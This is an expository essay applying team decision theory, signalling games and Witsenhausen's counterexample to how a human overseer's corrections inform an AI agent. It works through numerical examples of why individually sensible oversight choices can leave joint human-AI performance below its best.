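# When an overseer's own best decisions make joint human-AI oversight worse

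## Team theory and the oversight problem it describes

Team theory is the branch of decision theory that deals with people who want the same outcome but know different things. Economists developed it in the 1950s to analyse firms, and control engineers later applied it to systems with several controllers. It also applies to a human overseer (the person who supervises an AI and can approve, correct or stop what it does) working with an AI toward a shared goal, when each has facts the other lacks. The overseer's corrections then change the current case and also give the AI information about later ones.

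An AI agent might help write a company's billing software, with a senior engineer reviewing each change before it goes live. In one change, the agent uses an outside code library to convert dates, and the library gets some dates wrong. The engineer can patch the change by adding a line that works around the error, which takes a couple of minutes, or rewrite it to replace the library with the company's own code, which takes most of an hour. Customers get correct bills either way. The agent will write many more changes over the next few weeks, and whether it uses outside libraries in them will depend on what it inferred from her correction.

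The engineer knows whether the company has banned outside libraries for security reasons or whether this particular library was just a bad one, and the agent has no way to look this up. The agent, in turn, has read the whole codebase and knows which tests it ran, which alternatives it rejected, and how many of the waiting tasks would call for a library. The engineer sees little of that in the change she reviews.

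Software that learns from corrections in this way already exists. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a method that turns a user's explicit correction of a coding agent into a lasting rule with a set scope. The agent reuses the rule in later tasks, and later feedback can revise it. Deciding how widely a correction should apply is hard. In the customer-support system of *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), staff edit a language model's notes, and their edits go straight into the model's next prompts. But the developers check the edits, and sometimes rewrite them, before using them as training data, because some reflect one employee's preferences or the needs of a single case. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several algorithms for learning from edits and finds that none is always the right choice.

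### The team model

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the team as a deliberately simple kind of organization, a first step toward a theory of more complicated ones. In a dictionary entry, Radner (2018) places the theory of teams between the theory of one person deciding under uncertainty and the theory of games. Radner and Marschak (1955) worked on the mathematics in *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper published in 1962 under Radner's name, and their book *Economic Theory of Teams* followed in 1972. The field then moved slowly, which Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, attribute to conceptual and technical difficulties. They report substantial progress in the last two decades.

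Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, gives a plain statement of the problem. The world is in one of several states, and all members know in advance how likely each state is. Each member then observes something about the state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to everything a member might observe. A single payoff function, the same for every member, scores each combination of state and actions. The task is to choose all the policies together, before anyone observes anything, so that the expected payoff (the average over states, weighted by their probabilities) is as high as possible. For two members, that means choosing policies g and h to maximize

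E[u(s, g(x), h(y))]

where s is the state, x and y are what the two members observe, and u is the shared payoff.

To make the library case concrete with invented numbers, suppose the ban exists with probability 0.4. The agent's later work is worth 10 if its practice fits the facts (no libraries under a ban, free use of them otherwise) and 0 if it does not. A rewrite subtracts 2 for the engineer's time, and a patch subtracts nothing. The engineer observes whether there is a ban. The agent observes only which correction she made, setting aside its other private knowledge for now. Each has two possible actions for each of two possible observations, so each has four policies, and there are sixteen pairs to compare.

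### Centralized and decentralized information

A team's information structure specifies who knows what, and when, before each decision. Information is centralized if every decision draws on the same pooled knowledge, as if one person made them all, and decentralized if members decide on different knowledge. Arrow writes that "a decision cannot depend on more information than is available to the decision-maker," and treats this as a feasibility condition, like the condition that production cannot use more steel than exists. For teams with concave payoffs, Evstigneev and his co-authors also attach a shadow price to the information condition, as an economist would to a limited supply of steel.

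With centralized information the library case is trivial. The agent knows about the ban, the engineer always patches, and the team earns 10. How far decentralization pushes the payoff below that depends on what the members can tell each other, and the loss can be small. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, modelled a group of enterprises in which each manager knows the local production conditions and a separate resource manager knows the supply of a scarce input. They compared four information structures:

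- nobody communicates;
- the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise manager replies with a demand;
- the resource manager announces the supply and the enterprise managers report everything they know;
- everybody knows everything.

With quadratic production functions, one price and one demand per enterprise gave the same expected output as the full reports. The percentage loss relative to complete communication shrank to zero as the number of enterprises grew.

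So a single number can sometimes replace a full report, if it is the right one. The engineer's correction is a much cruder message than a demand schedule. She has two options, both meant to correct a date, and the more informative one takes her an hour.

### Person-by-person optimal and team-optimal

A pair of policies is team-optimal if no other pair has a higher expected payoff. It is person-by-person optimal if neither member can raise the expected payoff by changing only their own policy. Any team-optimal pair is also person-by-person optimal, because if one member could raise the expected payoff alone, the original pair would not be team-optimal. Arrow uses this fact as the first step of his solution. A person-by-person optimal pair is not always team-optimal, and four of the sixteen pairs are enough to show why.

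| Expected payoff | Agent keeps using libraries, whatever the correction | Agent stops using libraries after a rewrite, keeps using them after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer always patches | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Engineer rewrites if there is a ban, patches if not | 5.2 | 9.2 |

In the top-left pair of policies, the engineer always patches and the agent always carries on as before. The agent is right in the 60 percent of cases with no ban, so the team's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If only the engineer changes policy and rewrites under a ban, the agent still carries on, and the rewrites lower the payoff by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If only the agent changes policy and stops using libraries after a rewrite, the payoff stays the same because the engineer never rewrites. Policies outside the table don't help either. Any other pattern of rewriting only lowers the payoff, and an agent that gave up libraries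 after every patch would be right 40 percent of the time instead of 60. Since neither can raise the payoff by changing policy alone, the pair is person-by-person optimal.

With the bottom-right pair, the agent always ends up with the correct practice and the engineer uses a rewrite 40 percent of the time, so the team earns an average of 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. None of the sixteen pairs does better. The agent can learn about the ban only if the engineer corrects differently in the two situations, and the team loses least when the engineer uses the rewrite only in the rarer one.

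The two cells in the top row have the same payoff and the same visible behaviour. They differ only in how the agent would respond to a correction it never sees, but that difference determines whether the engineer can improve the payoff by changing only her own policy. If she starts to rewrite, she gains 3.2 from the top right cell but loses 0.8 from the top left. Always patching is also her solo-best policy, the best one if she ignores how her action affects the agent's beliefs.

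A company that improves its oversight one side at a time could retrain the agent on the engineer's corrections, then ask the engineer to adapt to the retrained agent, and stay at 6 indefinitely. The corrections on file are all patches, so they contain no evidence about what a rewrite would mean.

### Radner's theorem, and where it stops

Improving one member at a time does work in a large class of teams. A team is static if no member's action affects what another member observes, and dynamic otherwise. Radner's theorem says that in a static team whose payoff is concave and differentiable in the actions, a person-by-person optimal set of policies is also team-optimal. If the payoff is strictly concave, the best policies are unique. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) states the theorem for costs, so "convex"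 replaces "concave", and it lets actions range over all real numbers and adds conditions that keep the relevant expectations finite. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) recounts that Krainak and colleagues later relaxed a technical assumption in Radner's original version that had ruled out some applications.

In a static team, each member's observations stay the same whatever the others do, so two sets of policies can be averaged by taking the midpoint of the two actions for each observation. If the payoff is concave in the actions, the expected payoff is then concave in the policies. With two members, it can be pictured as a single hill with one member's policy along each axis. If the hill is smooth, a point where neither member can move higher by changing only their own policy is the summit.

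Arrow's example of a static team whose payoff is concave but has a kink shows why smoothness matters. Several managers each hold some of one resource, joint output equals the smallest contribution, and whatever a manager holds back has a fixed value in another use. Suppose there are two managers with one unit each, and a unit held back is worth 0.3. If both hold back everything, the team gets 0.6. If only one contributes their unit, the total falls to 0.3. If both contribute their units, the total is 1. Holding back everything is therefore person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal, because the total can rise above 0.6 only if both managers contribute.

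Oversight can get stuck in a poor arrangement even when the payoff has no kinks. Suppose the overseer knows a number x, zero on average, that measures how much more cautious than usual the AI should be. She sets a dial, and the AI sees the dial but not x and picks its level of caution v. The payoff is −(v − x)², which is smooth and concave and doesn't depend directly on the dial setting. The overseer can set the dial to x and the AI can copy it, or she can set it to −x and the AI can reverse the sign. Both arrangements earn 0, the maximum. If we average the two strategies, the dial always stands at 0, the AI always picks 0, and the expected payoff is minus the variance of x. If the expected payoff had a single peak, the midpoint between two arrangements couldn't be worse than both, so there must be at least two peaks with a lower point between them. That lower point is still person-by-person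 optimal, meaning that neither side can improve the payoff by changing only its own strategy, because the overseer gains nothing by moving a dial the AI ignores and the AI learns nothing from a dial that never moves.

Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, traced the same failure in teams with quadratic costs and Gaussian (bell-curve) uncertainty. In a static team, where no member's action affects what another observes, each member's best policy is linear in what that member observes, and the policies can be found by solving a set of linear equations. If an earlier action affects what a later member observes, the cost may no longer be convex in that action. The observation may also no longer be Gaussian, because its distribution depends on a policy that is still being solved for. The famous example is the control theorist Hans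 Witsenhausen's two-step problem of 1968.

Ho and Chu also found an exception. If each later member knows everything that the earlier members who influence it knew, it can work out their actions from their policies. Seeing the actions then adds no information, and the team reduces to a static one. They call such an information structure partially nested. An agent that could read the company's security decisions would be in that position, but the agent in the library case is not, because the engineer's correction is its only source of information about the fact behind that correction.

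### Bayes' rule

An AI that sees a correction has to update its beliefs about what the overseer knows. Bayes' rule gives the consistent way to do this. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and divided by the overall probability of the observation.

Real reviewers are less regular than the table assumes. Suppose the engineer rewrites the code 80 percent of the time when there is a ban, because she is sometimes in a hurry, and 20 percent of the time when there is none, because she sometimes dislikes the code. Out of 1,000 corrections, 400 happen under a ban, and 320 of those are rewrites. Of the 600 that happen without a ban, 120 are rewrites. So 320 of the 440 rewrites happen under a ban, and after seeing a rewrite the agent should raise its probability of a ban from 40 to about 73 percent. After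 a patch, it should lower that probability to 80 out of 560, or about 14 percent. With the payoffs above, the agent should give up libraries whenever the probability passes 50 percent, so a rewrite changes what it does.

Both results depend on the 80 and 20 percent rates, which describe the engineer's policy and not the particular correction. If she rewrote half the time in both situations, a rewrite would leave the agent's belief in a ban at 40 percent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the effect of a human action on the AI's belief depends on the entire human policy, including what the human would have done had the facts been different. An agent that assumes the wrong policy can do the arithmetic correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. If the engineer always patches, a patch is no evidence about the ban, but an agent that assumes the 80 and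 20 percent rates would lower its belief in a ban from 40 percent to 14 percent.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave AI research its standard model of a human and an AI with one goal, which later work mostly calls an assistance game. The model is a two-member team in which only the human knows the payoff function. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions, a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, and a reward function with an unknown parameter, θ. The first state and θ are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the current state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. In the library case, θ is whether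 the ban exists.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a pair of policies optimal if it is the best the human and the AI could do by coordinating perfectly before the human learns θ. Marschak and Radner use the same standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the AI's belief about θ, so the AI can discard the history behind that belief once it has updated the belief by Bayes' rule.

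The game has several versions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) reduces each round to a single exchange, in which a human policy maps the private fact to an action and an assistant policy maps that action to a response. The library case has the same form. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the game as a signalling game, an economic model with an informed sender and an uninformed receiver, except that the receiver aims to maximize the sender's utility. In all of these, only the human has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps the shared reward but adds a fact that only the AI observes, which is closer to the case of the engineer whose agent knows the codebase better than she does.

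Economists more often study hidden information where interests conflict. In a principal–agent problem, an employer designs pay so that an employee who would rather do something else does what the employer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with their own game, where any misalignment comes entirely from what the AI doesn't know. Pratt and Zeckhauser observe that members of a team have an automatic incentive to cooperate, so a central authority can simply give each one a policy. Groves and Radner, writing half a century before teams of two often included a computer, left incentives out on purpose and suggested picturing each manager as a computer that an engineer programs for the good of the whole system.

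Team theory assumes a shared payoff, which is a strong assumption about the human as much as about the AI. If the company judges the engineer by how many changes she clears in a day, she loses the hour that a rewrite takes, while the company benefits from the agent's better work. She then has a reason to patch that has nothing to do with information, and changing how the company judges her would help. She has no such reason in the table, where the payoffs count her hour as a loss to the team. The theory also wouldn't cover an agent whose training has left it with some aim of its own. Even when the goals agree, the two person-by-person optimal pairs in the library case differ by 3.2. A bonus tied to the team's payoff would not close that gap, because the engineer and the agent both already want the payoff of 9.2.

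## What "individually rational" means for an overseer

The engineer who always patches is hard to fault, yet her team earns 6 when it could earn 9.2. She might be choosing the best action for the case in hand, responding as well as she can to the agent as it now behaves, or looking after a payoff of her own. People call all of these "individually rational", but they fail for different reasons and need different repairs. (Economists who design contracts also use the phrase for a deal that a person would rather accept than refuse. That meaning plays no part here.)

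### Two types of overseer

Suppose an overseer privately knows something, such as whether a ban exists. This knowledge is her "type", which is A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. She handles one case herself. Her usual action is worth 1 for either type and is her solo-best action. An alternative does the same job but is worth 2 less, or −1. The AI sees her action and picks a response suited to A or to B, which is worth 10 if it matches her type and 0 if not. The shared payoff is the value of her action plus the value of the AI's response.

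| Who takes the alternative | AI always responds as if to type B | AI correctly infers what it can from her action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Type A only | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| Type B only | 6.6 | 9.6 |

If both types take the usual action, they pool. The AI learns nothing from the action, so its expected payoff depends only on how often its best initial guess is right, as in the pooling examples of *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026). Here the best guess is B, which is right 70 percent of the time, and the team earns 1 + 7 = 8.

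The two types separate if they act differently. Suppose only type A takes the alternative, so the team loses 2 in 30 percent of cases, or 0.6 on average. If the AI understands, it always matches the overseer's type and the team earns 1 − 0.6 + 10 = 10.4. If the AI doesn't understand and keeps responding as if to B, the team still loses the 0.6 and earns 7.4. If only type B took the alternative instead, the AI would learn just as much, but the team would lose 2 in 70 percent of cases and earn 9.6.

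*Information Revelation Through Signalling* (2022) uses the term semi-separating for anything between pooling and separating. An overseer who takes the alternative half the time when she is type A is semi-separating, and with an AI that understands her, the payoff would be halfway between the two, at 9.2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that in games of this kind with a common payoff, every optimal pair of policies is a mixture of optimal deterministic pairs. Comparing the sixteen deterministic pairs is therefore enough, and the highest payoff among them is 10.4. If the AI knew her type from the start, the team would get 11.

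### Solo-best, best response and private payoff

A solo-best overseer compares the usual action's payoff of 1 with the alternative's −1 and takes the usual action, without considering how the AI will interpret it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls such a person "solipsistic". If the AI would have understood the alternative, she has ignored an effect worth 10 to avoid losing 2.

Economists have studied a similar failure in herds, where people choose in turn and can see earlier choices. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a cascade occurs when someone's best choice no longer depends on what they privately know. The next person then learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. In the basic model, a cascade almost surely occurs, and all but the first few people probably end up making the same choice.

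Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, asked how people should choose if the goal were the discounted sum of everyone's payoffs. They found that the range of beliefs at which learning stops shrinks but does not disappear. An earlier version, *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, describes the optimal choices as a team equilibrium in which people should lean against the action they would prefer if they considered only themselves. The analogy with oversight is imperfect because the loss in an ordinary herd falls on the people who come later, while the AI's later work is part of the overseer's own payoff. If she ignores that work, she is making a mistake by her own standard, and telling her so may be enough to correct it.

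An overseer who gives a best response considers all the consequences of her action, including how the AI will react to it, but treats the AI's policy as fixed. If the AI treats the alternative action as a sign that she is type A, she takes it whenever she is type A, and the team gets 9 instead of 1. If the AI responds as if she were type B whatever she does, she sticks with the usual action, and the two are in a coordination trap like the engineer and the agent who stay at 6. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* finds a similar gap when the AI has information to convey and the human doesn't treat its request for review as evidence.

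The best action for someone deciding alone can differ from their best response to what others do, even when everyone wants the same thing. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* analyses voters who all prefer the better of two options but have different evidence about which it is. In its model, sincere voting (each person voting for the option their own evidence favours) is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that some voter could do better by changing only their own vote. A vote matters only when the others are closely divided, so a rational voter considers what that division implies about the others' evidence.

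The overseer's own payoff may also leave out the AI's 10, as it would for an engineer whose company counts only the changes she clears. The overseer then has an incentive problem, and takes the usual action even if she knows the AI would understand the alternative perfectly.

All three overseers can leave the same record, which shows the usual action in every case. A manager who reads only that record can't tell which problem the team has. Training the overseer to think about the AI's later work won't help if her pay depends on something else. If the AI ignores the alternative, neither training her nor changing her pay will help.

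### The argument for deviating

The case for departing from the solo-best policy rests on five premises:

- The overseer and the AI share one payoff.
- The overseer knows something that would improve the AI's decision.
- The AI acts after seeing her action.
- Her solo-best action is the same whatever she knows.
- A separating action costs less than the AI's better response is worth.

If all the conditions hold in the two-type example, some pair of policies in which the overseer departs from her solo-best action earns more than any pair in which she keeps to it. Because this result compares pairs of policies, whether she should deviate on her own also depends on how the AI will interpret the deviation.

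Without **a shared payoff**, type B might want the AI to mistake her for type A. If that were worth more than 2 to her, she would take the alternative too, and the AI would again learn nothing. The same problem arises in Michael Spence's model of the job market, where workers know their own ability and can reveal it to employers through a costly signal such as a degree. In the version that *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* studies, a separating and a pooling equilibrium both survive if the difference in wages is at least what the signal costs an able worker and at most what it costs a less able one. The signal therefore has to be too expensive for the less able worker to fake. A team with a shared payoff doesn't need that difference in cost. The alternative lowers the payoff by 2 for both types, but a type B overseer who passed for type A would get −1 instead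 of 11.

The signal must tell the AI something useful. If the AI could look up her type, the team would earn 11 without any signal, and the alternative would be a pure loss. It would also be a pure loss if one response suited both types, because the AI would do the same thing whatever it learned. A type can also be too rare to matter much. If type A had a probability of 0.01, separating would beat pooling by only 0.08, which may not justify the effort of agreeing on the signal.

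Suppose the AI had to respond before she acted, or could see only the corrected bill, which looks the same after a patch and a rewrite. Her action could then no longer affect the AI's 10, so she would maximize the shared payoff by maximizing her own part of it. The most the team could earn would be 8, and the solo-best policy would be team-optimal. If the AI can read even a single log line showing which she chose, the team becomes dynamic again and the problem returns. Removing that line solves this problem, though other coordination problems can remain, as Arrow's example of two managers shows.

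Types A and B have the same solo-best action. If their solo-best actions differed, the AI could tell the types apart without the overseer having to do anything else, and the team would earn 11. Some corrections work this way. An editor who deletes a false sentence also shows which sentence was false.

Solo-best actions can also partially pool. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human will add one before the robot adds another. The human wants one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, so the human has to place one there. The second needs one block at the side and one on top, so the human can place a block in either position.

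The robot is a literal AI, which means that it assumes the human's actions are solo-best. When it sees a block at the side, it reasons that a person who wanted the second shape would have put it there half the time. If its initial belief in the first shape was 0.2, the new belief is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

so it puts its own block on top and builds the second shape. A block on top from the human would have led to the second shape as well. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the first shape is below one third, a human who wants that shape has no move that will get it built.

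In this case, a person who wants the second shape can fix the problem without any loss by always starting on top. A block at the side then indicates the first shape. This works only if the robot expects it, which requires a pragmatic AI, meaning one that assumes people choose their actions partly to inform it.

Deviating helps the team only if it costs less than the team gains from a better-informed AI. If the cost of the alternative rises from 2 to 12, the team earns 11 − 3.6 = 7.4 when type A deviates and the AI understands, which is less than the 8 from pooling. The overseer's solo-best policy is then the right one, even though the AI gives the wrong response in 30 percent of cases.

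### Which type should deviate

Let p be the probability of the rarer type, c the signalling cost (what she gives up on the case in hand) and g what the AI gains by matching her type. Let v be the value of the usual action. Pooling earns v + (1 − p)g, because the AI guesses the commoner type. If the rarer type deviates and the AI understands, the team earns v − pc + g. The difference is

p(g − c),

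which is positive whenever c is less than g. With the numbers in the example it is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

Under pooling, the AI already gives the more common type the right response, so all its errors fall on the rarer type. If the rarer type deviates, the team incurs the cost only in cases where it also gets the benefit, so the probability p affects how much the team gains but not whether it gains. If the more common type deviates, the team incurs the cost in 70 percent of cases to correct errors in the other 30 percent, and its payoff changes by pg − (1 − p)c. In the example, this change is positive only if the cost is below about 4.3. At a cost of 6, a deviation by type A (the rarer type) would still add 1.2 to the team's payoff, while a deviation by type B would reduce it by 1.2.

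The rarer type should therefore deviate whenever the loss from signalling is smaller than the AI's gain, provided that both types would lose the same amount. If the losses differ, the type with the smaller expected loss (its probability multiplied by its loss) should deviate instead. Suppose type A has probability 0.3 and a loss of 6, while type B has probability 0.7 and a loss of 2. The team loses 1.8 on average if A deviates and 1.4 if B does, so the more common type, B, should deviate.

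The gain g covers every later case in which the AI uses what it learned. If a correct inference is worth only 0.5 per case, a signal that loses 2 breaks even after four cases and produces a net gain from the fifth.

### What the AI makes of an unexpected action

Pooling is person-by-person optimal only if the AI responds in certain ways to the alternative action. If neither type ever takes that action, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the AI should believe on seeing it, because the formula divides zero by zero. The AI's policy still has to specify a response. If the AI thinks type B is more likely, it responds as if to B, and deviating lowers the payoff by 2 for either type. If it thinks type A is more likely, a type A overseer who deviates raises the payoff from 1 to 9, so pooling is no longer person-by-person optimal.

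There are reasons to hold either belief. The overseer might have chosen the alternative by accident. If both types slip equally often, seeing the alternative leaves the AI's probability for type A at 0.3, so the AI is right to respond as if she were type B. For that probability to rise above one half, type A has to take the alternative more than 7/3 times as often as type B. If each type takes it by accident in 1 percent of cases, type A must therefore take it in more than 2.3 percent of her cases before the AI should change its response. An overseer who tries the signal once with an AI that is used to slips can expect the AI to treat it as another slip.

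The action might instead be deliberate. A type B overseer already gets 11 from the usual action and could get at most 9 from the alternative. A type A overseer gets only 1 from the usual action and could get 9 from the alternative. Only type A could have a reason to choose the alternative, so an AI that assumed the choice was deliberate should respond as if the overseer were type A. Game theorists call this test the intuitive criterion. It would end the pooling arrangement in the example once the overseer knew the AI applied it.

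She may not know whether the AI will understand the alternative. Suppose she is type A and believes that it will with probability r, and that otherwise it will respond as if she were type B. Deviating lowers her payoff by 2 for certain and raises it by 10 with probability r, so it is worthwhile if r is above 0.2. In general, if she loses c by deviating and gains g when the AI understands, r has to exceed c/g. When c is small and g is large, she doesn't need much confidence that the AI will understand.

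### Would a fully rational overseer already deviate?

One could object that a fully rational overseer would consider from the start how her action affects the AI, so rationality can't be blamed when the team ends up with 8.

The objection is right, and it settles the matter for the solo-best overseer. If the AI would have understood her, she optimized too narrowly, and her policy was best for only one case. But the objection doesn't settle it for an overseer whose AI ignores the alternative. However carefully she counts the effect of her action, she will find that it is zero. Her reasoning is sound, and the problem is how her policy and the AI's fit together.

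More rounds of the same reasoning don't necessarily help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that one round of best responses, starting from a literal AI, reaches an optimal pair in games where the human can signal every goal clearly and without loss, but notes that one round may fall short in other games. It falls short in the two-type example because a literal AI treats the alternative as equally bad for both types, and seeing it leaves the AI's belief at 0.3. An overseer who anticipates this gains nothing by deviating, so she pools. An AI that anticipates her pooling learns nothing from her actions. The next round therefore starts from the same place, and the team stays at 8.

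Some person-by-person optimal pair always earns at least as much as a solo-best overseer and her AI, because the team-optimal pair is itself person-by-person optimal. The same reasoning appears in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, where McLennan (1998) used simple properties of common-interest games to show that theorems about how well groups do when members vote sincerely carry over to rational voters. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) analyses optimal policy pairs and best responses separately, and describes teaching by the human as emerging in optimal solutions. An overseer and an AI that only respond to each other's current policies may never reach such a solution.

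Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, discuss the simplest version of the trap, a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose H or L. Both get 2 if they both choose H, 1 if they both choose L, and nothing if they differ. Virtually everyone in experiments chooses H, but standard game theory can't explain why, since each player has a reason to choose H only if the other will. Caring more about the other player makes no difference, because their payoffs are always equal and any weighted average of the two is the same number. Gold and Colman argue that it does help for each player to ask what the two of them want and what their own part in it would be. This is enough only if each also knows that the other is reasoning the same way.

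The overseer's trap is easier to leave than Hi-Lo. In Hi-Lo, a player who switches from L to H alone loses 1. An AI that starts to treat the alternative as a sign of type A loses nothing while the overseer keeps pooling, except when the overseer slips, because it otherwise never sees the alternative. So the AI's developer can move first. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* uses a related fact to simplify the search for a good pair of policies. Any assistant policy can be matched with the human's best response to it, so only the assistant's policy is left to choose. In the example, that reduces sixteen pairs to four policies. With the overseer's best response, an AI that always responds as if to A earns the team 4, and one that always responds as if to B earns 8. An AI that takes the alternative as a sign of B and the usual action as a sign of A earns 9.6, and one that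 does the reverse earns 10.4.

This works only if the overseer knows which policy the AI has. She can't learn it from experience while she pools, because an AI that would understand the alternative and one that would ignore it respond to her usual action in the same way. Either the developer has to tell her, or she has to give up 2 units of payoff to find out.

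## Actions that carry information and why the best joint policy is hard to find

With two types of overseer and two actions, comparing every pair of policies takes a few minutes. Real overseers know more than one fact and have more than two ways to correct an AI, so the number of pairs soon becomes too large to compare them all. The difficulty depends a lot on the information structure, because an action only needs to carry information that the member who acts later doesn't already have.

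### Who knows what the earlier member knew

An information structure is classical if each team member who acts knows everything that earlier members knew when they acted. For example, an engineer who reviews code in the morning, keeps complete notes and returns to it in the afternoon knows everything her earlier self knew.

In a partially nested structure, a later member must know everything an earlier member knew only if the earlier member's action affects what the later one observes. Suppose two engineers each correct a different agent and share all their notes with that agent. Neither agent sees the notes given to the other, so the structure isn't classical, but it is partially nested because each agent knows everything behind the corrections it receives.

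In a nonclassical structure, one member's action affects what a later member observes, but the later member lacks some of the information that the action was based on, as in the library case.

Signalling has no value in classical and partially nested structures, because the later member can already work out the earlier action. In these structures, a more legible correction can't improve the agent's later work, and anything sacrificed for legibility is wasted.

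### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Witsenhausen's problem of 1968 is the standard example of a nonclassical team. It has two controllers and one number. To make it concrete, suppose a grain store holds x₀ tonnes more than it should (or less, if x₀ is negative). An overseer knows x₀ exactly. She can add u₁ tonnes, or remove grain if u₁ is negative, which leaves a surplus of x₁ = x₀ + u₁. Then an AI weighs the store on scales with a random error v and reads y = x₁ + v. It removes u₂ tonnes, leaving a surplus of x₂ = x₁ − u₂. Moving grain is expensive for the overseer and free for the AI, and the team wants to minimize

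E[k²u₁² + x₂²].

The overseer's move can depend only on x₀, and the AI's can depend only on y. The surplus x₀ and the scale error v both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of σ tonnes and 1 tonne respectively. In the standard case, σ = 5 and k = 0.2, so the overseer's penalty is 0.04 per squared tonne.

If the AI also knew x₀, the overseer would do nothing, the AI would remove exactly x₀, and the cost would be zero. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, prove that the minimum cost is also zero for any number of controllers acting in sequence, if each knows what the earlier ones knew and the cost counts only the final error and the effort of every controller except the last.

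Without that knowledge, the overseer can cancel the surplus herself at an average cost of 0.04 × 25 = 1, or leave it all to the AI, whose errors then cost 25/26, or about 0.962. The obvious compromise is a pair of linear policies, in which she leaves a fixed share of the surplus and the AI removes an amount proportional to its reading. Linear policies are best when a single controller with perfect memory makes both decisions. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, describe the natural conjecture that they would also be best for teams.

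It doesn't carry over, because a nonlinear policy beats every linear one here. In a 2008 review of the problem, Ho gives the lowest cost of any linear policy as 1 − k² = 0.96, barely better than doing nothing. The overseer can reach that total by removing either about 4 percent of the surplus or about 96 percent. Witsenhausen's alternative uses only the sign of the surplus. The overseer changes any surplus of grain to exactly 5 tonnes and any shortage to exactly 5 tonnes, which lowers the total to 0.404.

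| Policy | Cost of the overseer's moves | Cost of the AI's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer does nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear pair | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two values, +5 and −5 | 0.404 | under 0.001 | 0.404 |
| Four sloping steps on each side of zero | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

The figures in the last row come from *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012). Mehmetoglu and colleagues found a fifth step on each side, which lowered the total only in the sixth decimal place, to 0.166923. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) used a general-purpose search program to reach the lowest reliable value, 0.166897, which is just over a sixth of the best linear cost. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) lists 0.16,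 but the number of steps in its policy equals the number of points in its numerical integration, so I wouldn't rank that figure against the others.

### Why a few well-spaced values are easy to read

A rough calculation shows why the total penalty is lower. Suppose the overseer always moves the surplus to the nearest multiple of some spacing d, and the AI rounds its reading to the nearest multiple. Her moves then fall about evenly between −d/2 and d/2, so the average penalty for them is about 0.04 × d²/12. The AI removes exactly the right amount unless the scales are off by more than d/2, when it is usually wrong by d.

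| Spacing (tonnes) | Cost of moves | Cost of misreadings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.728 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.097 | 0.217 |
| 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
| 8 | 0.213 | 0.004 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 0.333 | under 0.001 | 0.333 |

Increasing the spacing from 4 to 7 triples the cost of the moves but cuts the cost of misreadings by a factor of about 30, because large errors on a bell curve are so rare. Beyond 7, few misreadings remain, so wider spacing makes the moves more costly with little benefit. Witsenhausen's two values are 10 tonnes apart, which is more than necessary, and large surpluses must be moved a long way to reach one of them.

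In the best policies researchers have found, the rounding steps slope slightly, so the overseer leaves a little of the original variation in place. The slope reduces the overseer's moves in proportion to its size, while the extra error grows with its square, so some slope is always better than none. By this calculation, the best slope is about 4 percent. With two quantities to round instead of one, the rounded values form a grid, and *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) notes that a hexagonal grid would do better than a square one.

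### Both policies have to change

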